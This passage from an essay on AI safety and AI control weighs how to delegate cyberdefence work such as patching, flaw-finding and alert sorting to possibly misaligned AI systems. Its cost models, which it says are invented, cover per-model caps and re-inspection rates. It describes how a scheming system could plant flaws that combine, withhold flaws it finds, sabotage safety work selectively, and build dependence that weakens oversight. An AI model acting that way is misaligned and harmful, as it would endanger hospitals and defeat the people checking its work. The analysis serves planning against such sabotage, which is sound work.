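deliberate flaws. To keep this to 10, c can be at most 20%. No model may write more than 2,000 fixes, and the programme needs at least five model families.

| Honest flaws tolerated | Deliberate flaws tolerated from one model | Share to re-inspect | Cap on one model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 55 | 25 | 12% | 50% |
| 50 | 10 | 24% | 20% |
| 40 | 5 | 48% | 10% |
| 18 | 1 | 100% | 2% |

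The last row is hardly practical, as it requires 50 model families and 20,000 hours of re-inspection. A planner who can't accept more than 18 honest flaws needs better routine checks or fewer jobs.

If people assign the fixes at random, dividing the work also lets them compare the five models' fault rates, because each model faces equally difficult work on average. But even if inspectors found every flaw, one model would have to leave about 18 extra flaws in its 2,000 fixes for them to have an 80% chance of noticing the difference. The assumed 1% is therefore, if anything, optimistic.

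The cap leaves the average number of deliberate flaws unchanged. If each model has a 5% chance of being a saboteur, the average is 2.5 whether one model writes everything or five share the work. Using five models raises the chance that at least one is a saboteur from 5% to about 23%, if the chances are independent, but each saboteur can leave only 10 flaws instead of 50. The cap is worth its drawbacks if 50 flaws from one source would do much more than five times the harm of 10, which is plausible when flaws combine. It achieves little if all five models have the same bad aim.

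It could also increase the number of honest flaws. If the fifth-best model makes mistakes in 4% of its fixes instead of 2%, its 2,000 fixes would contain 40 more flaws, and about ten of those would survive the routine checks and the re-inspection. The planner would be accepting about ten more honest flaws for certain to limit a saboteur who may not exist.

### Where the limits conflict

Using more suppliers exposes the defences to more companies. If five models each write a fifth of the fixes, and a model from another family reviews each one, every model sees about 4,000 fixes, or 40% of the total. Suppose each supplier has a 2% chance per year of having its records stolen. The chance of a theft from at least one of the five is nearly 10%, compared with 2% for a single supplier. Each theft would expose fewer fixes, but the average exposure doubles because two suppliers hold the details of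 each fix.

This matters much more for hospitals' private networks than for public code. A sensible compromise is to spread the public code across many models and give each hospital's private systems to one fixed pair of models, an author and a reviewer.

Releasing patches more slowly leaves known flaws open for longer. Suppose 1% of machines get a patch at once, another 9% after two days, 40% after five days and the remaining half after ten. The average machine then waits about a week, while attackers can study the patch on the machines that already have it. CISA recognizes this conflict and tells software makers to improve their release process rather than slow it down. It also suggests that urgent security fixes may need a different speed from routine updates. If attackers are already using a flaw, defenders may be able to hold the patch in the first group for only a few hours.

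Keeping detailed records conflicts with the limits on knowledge, because an archive that lets inspectors re-examine every fix would also be very useful to an attacker. The programme can reduce the danger by giving the archive to an organization that supplies none of the models, keeping it offline, and adding the most sensitive details about a flaw only after it has been fixed everywhere. None of the AI systems doing the work should be able to read the archive.

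Finding sabotage can also do harm. The Bank of England considers a loss of confidence the most likely way for a technical failure to become a financial crisis, because confidence is hard to restore. If hospitals learned that a saboteur had written some of their patches, they might stop installing patches altogether and leave thousands of known flaws open. With a record of which model wrote each patch, they could hold back the sabotaging model's 2,000 patches for re-inspection and keep installing the other 8,000.

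## Deciding which jobs to hand over once totals are counted

Refusing a defensive programme also carries risk, because the 10,000 flaws are in the software whether or not an AI system fixes them, and attackers are using their own AI systems to look for them. A planner therefore has to compare the programme with the alternatives, including leaving the flaws unfixed. Human engineers could write the fixes, more slowly and with mistakes of their own. The AI system could do the same work more slowly, giving people longer to examine it. A weaker system that people understand better could fix as many of the flaws as it can.

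### A simple rule

Let B be the harm that the programme should prevent on average, after subtracting the harm from its honest mistakes. Let p be the chance that the system is misaligned. Let H be the harm that a misaligned system could do with the whole programme, including the flaws it left, what it learned and the dependence it created. The programme is better than doing nothing if

B > pH.

Handing over the jobs is the best choice only if B − pH is also higher than for any alternative. The easiest mistake is to use the harm from one bad patch for H instead of the total harm, which lets almost any programme pass.

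### The same 60 flaws in two programmes

Suppose the system closes 10,000 known flaws within a few weeks, and its patches add 60 new ones that get past the routine checks. Suppose also that attackers exploit 1% of open flaws in a year and that each exploited flaw costs $2 million. An open flaw then costs $20,000 a year on average, so closing 10,000 of them prevents about $200 million of harm in the first year. These figures are invented to show how the rule works.

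If the 60 new flaws are random, the system doesn't know where they are, and they are no more useful together than separately. They cost 60 × $20,000, or $1.2 million, whatever the system's aims. The programme comes out almost $199 million ahead, and the planner hardly needs to think about alignment.

Now keep the same counts, but suppose that a misaligned system would know where all 60 flaws are and could use them together to shut down the 600 hospitals in the earlier example for 24 days. That would cost about $6 billion. If the chance of misalignment is 5%, the expected loss is

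5% × $6 billion = $300 million,

and the programme is about $101 million worse than doing nothing. An auditor who counted flaws would find 10,000 removed and 60 added in both programmes, and would have no reason to treat them differently.

With flaws that work together, the programme would break even if p were 3.3% instead of 5%, H were $4 billion instead of $6 billion, or attackers exploited 1.5% of open flaws instead of 1%. None of these changes is big, so the answer depends most on the input the planner knows least about. That is probably H, since the same 60 flaws can cost $1.2 million or $6 billion, a 5,000-fold difference.

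Estimates of p vary less. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* gives its author's odds from early 2024 for three ways that training could lead to catastrophic misalignment, ranging from 5–10% for the least likely to 20–25% for the most likely. These odds concern future training at larger scale, so they are only a loose guide to a patching system in use today. But even a planner who can't choose between 1% and 25% is unsure by only a factor of 25, compared with 5,000. The number of new flaws matters least, because another 60 random ones would add only $1.2 million to the cost.

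So the most useful thing to investigate is which parts of the software would be dangerous if they failed together, and who could make that happen. Dividing the work among five models would leave the expected loss at $300 million if each model could do a fifth of the harm. If each could do only a twenty-fifth, because many of the flaws are useless without the others, the expected loss would fall to $60 million and the programme would be worth running.

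The rule is cautious because it assumes that a misaligned system would do its worst. A planner could also multiply by the chance that the system can carry out the sabotage and the chance that nobody notices in time. With the made-up 30% and 50% used earlier, the expected loss falls to $45 million and the programme passes easily. With the 60% and 80% for a more capable model, the expected loss is $144 million and the programme still passes, but by about a third as much.

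### Comparing the alternatives

To put the alternatives on the same scale, assume that:

- Human engineers fix 4,000 of the flaws at a steady pace over the year, so each of those flaws stays open for six months on average.
- The strong AI system, working slowly, fixes all 10,000 at a steady pace over the year, and the extra scrutiny halves the expected loss from sabotage.
- The weaker system closes only 7,000 flaws and makes honest mistakes twice as often, but people know it well enough to put its chance of misalignment at 1%.

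| Option | Harm prevented in the first year | Net benefit if new flaws are random | Net benefit if a misaligned system could use them together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong AI system, at full speed | $200 million | $199 million | −$101 million |
| Strong AI system, slowly | $100 million | $99 million | −$51 million |
| Weaker, better understood system | $140 million | $138 million | $78 million |
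| Human engineers | $40 million | $40 million | $40 million |
| Leaving the flaws open | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

The figure for humans doesn't include sabotage by employees. Such sabotage does happen, but each engineer writes a small share of the fixes, and engineers don't all have the same aims.

Slow work does badly here because it halves the benefit along with the risk. To be worth doing, it would have to cut the expected loss by about two thirds, so people would have to use the extra time for checks that find sabotage instead of just waiting longer between releases.

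Slowing the patches is different from slowing the development of more capable AI. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports on a statement whose signatories, including leaders of several AI companies, want governments to develop the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". During such a slowdown, defenders could keep patching with existing models, and attackers would have to wait longer for better ones.

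If a misaligned system could use the flaws together, the weaker system is the best single option. Also giving the flaws it can't fix to the human engineers would be better still. If they fixed 2,000 of those harder flaws over the year, the combined benefit would be about $98 million. Using the strong system is better than leaving the flaws open if its chance of misalignment is below 3.3%, but it is better than using the weaker system only if that chance is below about 2%.

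Ryan Greenblatt gives a more general argument for weaker systems in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*. He expects less capable AIs to be easier to oversee and less likely to be scheming (secretly working against the people they serve). If people must hand control of AI risk to AI systems, he would choose ones only slightly more capable than the work requires. Both reasons seem to apply to patches too, though he isn't writing about them. The weaker system must still be capable enough for the job, and some fixes will always be beyond it.

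Leaving flaws open may be getting more expensive, now that AI helps separate groups find the same ones. If attackers exploited 2% of open flaws in a year instead of 1%, the strong system would come out about $98 million ahead, even if a misaligned one could use its flaws together. But the weaker system would come out about $217 million ahead. Urgency is therefore a good reason to act, but a much weaker reason to choose the strong system, which people understand least.

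### The six jobs, ranked again

The original ranking was based on how much harm one bad output could do. The new one is based on what a misaligned system could gain from doing thousands of jobs of the same kind, assuming the programme already has limits such as a cap on each model's share and reviewers from another model family. Both rankings are matters of judgement.

| Job | Old place | Correlation between flaws | Knowledge gained | Leverage | New place | Trust needed now |
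| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Machine-checked proofs about code | 1 | Low, if people write and test the specifications | Low, except when a proof fails | Low | 1 | Very low |
| Writing patches | 4 | High | Medium, and much of it soon goes out of date | Low | 2 | Medium |
| Translating old code into a memory-safe language | 2 | High | High | Medium | 3 | Medium |
| Finding flaws | 3 | Medium: copies miss the same flaws | Very high | Medium | 4 | Medium to high |
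| Designing biological countermeasures | 6 | Medium: many people rely on one design | High | Medium | 5 | High |
| Sorting security alerts | 5 | High: one blind spot affects every site | Very high | Very high | 6 | High |

**Machine-checked proof** is still the first job to hand over. Ten thousand valid proofs are as trustworthy as one, because the same small checker tests them all, and anyone can rerun it if the system that wrote them disappears. The system learns little about public code that a careful reader couldn't, except when it fails to find a proof, which may mean the code has a flaw. People should therefore collect the failed attempts and have another system look at them.

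Proof should rank above patching among the jobs to hand over only if people control the specifications. If one system writes all the specifications and nobody reviews them, the same omission could appear in thousands of them, and the proofs would still be valid. Proof should then rank below patching, because a maintainer might read a patch.

**Writing patches** moves up two places in the ranking, though it needs as much trust as before. The system has to learn about a flaw to fix it, but somebody has already recorded that flaw, and the knowledge loses most of its value once users install the patch. A patch also keeps working if people withdraw the system that wrote it, and another model or a person can write the next one. The main danger is correlation, since many patches could share the same mistake, but the defender has a short, permanent record of every change that people can search for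 it.

Translation drops from second to third in the ranking and now needs medium trust. Running the old and new programs side by side is a good check on one program, but the AI could repeat the same flaw in every program it translates. People who understood the old code may not understand the new version, and going back gets harder the longer the old code goes unmaintained. Translation would rank even lower without the automatic protection of a memory-safe language.

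Although each report is easy to check, **finding flaws** falls from third to fourth because the system learns of flaws over thousands of searches and could withhold some of them. Withholding a flaw is also harder to detect later than writing a bad patch, because it leaves nothing to examine. Flaw-finding could move back up to third if people routinely repeat the searches with a different system and quickly patch what they find.

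**Biological countermeasures** move up one place only because alert sorting falls below them. The job needs as much trust as before because one bad design could still do great harm. But a programme would produce few designs, each would go through long trials, and a finished vaccine works without help from the system that designed it. The main danger is therefore concentrated sabotage, which the original ranking already accounted for.

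Sorting alerts comes last because it scores badly in all three new columns. A single system can learn the daily behaviour of many networks, miss the same kind of attack on all of them, and leave operators with no other account of what happened. A programme could still use AI here, but people or an unrelated system would have to recheck some of the dismissed alerts, and each site would need a tested way to operate without the AI.

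The order also assumes that a different system does each job. A single system that finds flaws, writes patches and sorts alerts could control which weaknesses people hear about, how those get fixed, and whether anyone notices an attack on the unreported ones. A planner who can use only two model families should give flaw-finding to one and patching to the other before splitting either job between them.

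### Using AI labour before alignment is solved

People who disagree about relying on AI labour often disagree about the inputs to the rule. Some expect p to be high, some think H has no upper limit once a system is capable enough, and others think the alternatives are worse than they look.

Carlsmith makes the last of these arguments. He expects safety work to fall behind without AI labour unless the world holds capabilities back for a long time, and he worries about how hard that would be. He thinks it would be "extremely foolish" to give up on AI labour now, before anyone has seriously tried to use it well. The equivalent argument for defensive work, inferred from his view, is that human patching gets less adequate every year as attackers' tools improve. This supports using some AI system, though not necessarily the strongest.

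One of Carlsmith's three main objections to his own strategy is that people may be unable to evaluate the work well enough to tell whether they are getting real help. In a follow-up essay on alignment research, he is less worried about this in cybersecurity, where good work is easier to tell from bad, and he adds that better evaluation makes sabotage harder to get away with. That is a fair point about a single patch, but it probably applies less to a programme, where a defender may evaluate every patch correctly by the available tests and still not know whether 60 flaws fit together.

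A power-seeking system might also engage in *differential sabotage*, doing worse work on safety than on other tasks because it wouldn't want the safety work to succeed. This suggests a test that Carlsmith doesn't propose. A defender could give the same system a mixture of defensive jobs and ordinary programming jobs of equal difficulty, then compare the fault rates. If the rates were 3% on defensive jobs and 2% on ordinary ones, inspecting about 3,000 of each would give an 80% chance of noticing the difference. Ten deliberate flaws in 10,000 jobs would be far too few to detect this way, and matching the difficulty of the two kinds of job would be hard. But the test doesn't need a baseline from a different model or from human engineers.

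His remaining objection is that a system able to help this much might also have dangerous options of its own, up to disempowering humanity. These options depend on the job, and he considers military enforcement unusually dangerous. He would accept work from a possibly scheming system only if people could get its full effort, confirm that the work is good and unsabotaged, and block its routes to catastrophe, including any that the work itself opens up. Even then, he would look for another plan first and treat the arrangement as temporary, using it to produce enough research to rule out scheming later.

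For patching, these conditions would mean giving the programme an end date and re-estimating H at each renewal, because the system's knowledge and leverage grow as it works. Carlsmith worries a bit that delegating work could weaken human understanding, but thinks the benefits are likely to be worth it if the AIs behave broadly as intended, which a low-trust programme can't assume.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) rejects using the strategy with superintelligence. MIRI's *The Problem* calls plans to align a superintelligent system with the help of unaligned AI "unsound", and says survival will probably require a long delay in building such a system. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% without an aggressive response from governments. If the risk is that high, no amount of patching could justify using a system powerful enough to cause extinction.

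Fixing a memory bug takes a far less powerful system than the ones MIRI's argument is about, so the argument doesn't directly rule out patching with today's models. MIRI's warning about infrastructure is more relevant. It wants governments to be able to shut down advanced AI, which gets harder and more expensive as the economy comes to depend on it. MIRI thinks people could still keep critical infrastructure from becoming dependent, but may be running out of time to do so. This suggests that someone who accepts MIRI's view could support proofs and patches, which keep working after a shutdown, while opposing an AI system that sorts alerts for every hospital.

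In *The Compendium*, a broader case about extinction risk, Leahy, Alfour and colleagues argue that plans to align AI step by step with AI's help have an "ordering error" (quoted by Carlsmith), because people need alignment before they can use AI safely and effectively. They say such plans assume alignment gets solved at some point without explaining how. This objection is weak against a single machine-checked proof, since nobody has to trust the system that wrote it, but it is much stronger against a whole programme. If the argument for approving 10,000 patches eventually depends on the system being unlikely to want to combine any flaws it planted, the planner is relying on alignment and should have to say where the evidence for it comes from.

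Much of this dispute is about how capable a useful system has to be. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* quotes a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that an AI able to solve alignment would have to be smarter than humanity's geniuses, and so too dangerous to trust beforehand. The paper replies that AI agents might be enough if people could trust them with research tasks that take a year. Patching is easier than either, and current models already do a lot of it, so the book's argument is weak for patching. But this reply depends on agents that people can trust, which a low-trust programme lacks. *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* takes a middle position, that people should use AI more and more in safety research but can't just hope that an "AI scientist" will solve the problem.

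Greenblatt's conditions apply to full deference, in which AI systems do nearly all the work of managing AI risk and people would be in trouble if those systems were badly misaligned. The systems must not be scheming. They must also have good judgement and do careful work on open-ended questions where nobody can check the answers, over the equivalent of years or decades of human effort. He thinks deferring in a rush would be very risky, but might still be the best option if people run out of time.

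Greenblatt says that his discussion applies much less to small tasks that people can check, so a patching programme doesn't have to meet these conditions at the start. But Redwood Research describes a range between treating AIs as completely untrusted and deferring to them fully, and a programme can move towards deference without anyone deciding that it should. If a hospital's staff can no longer run their defences without the system, and rely on it alone for 96% of their security decisions, they have in practice deferred to it on those decisions. It then seems reasonable to ask for the evidence Greenblatt wants, that the system isn't scheming and works well where nobody can check. If the developer can't provide this, the hospital should take back enough of the decisions, and keep enough trained people, to manage without the system.
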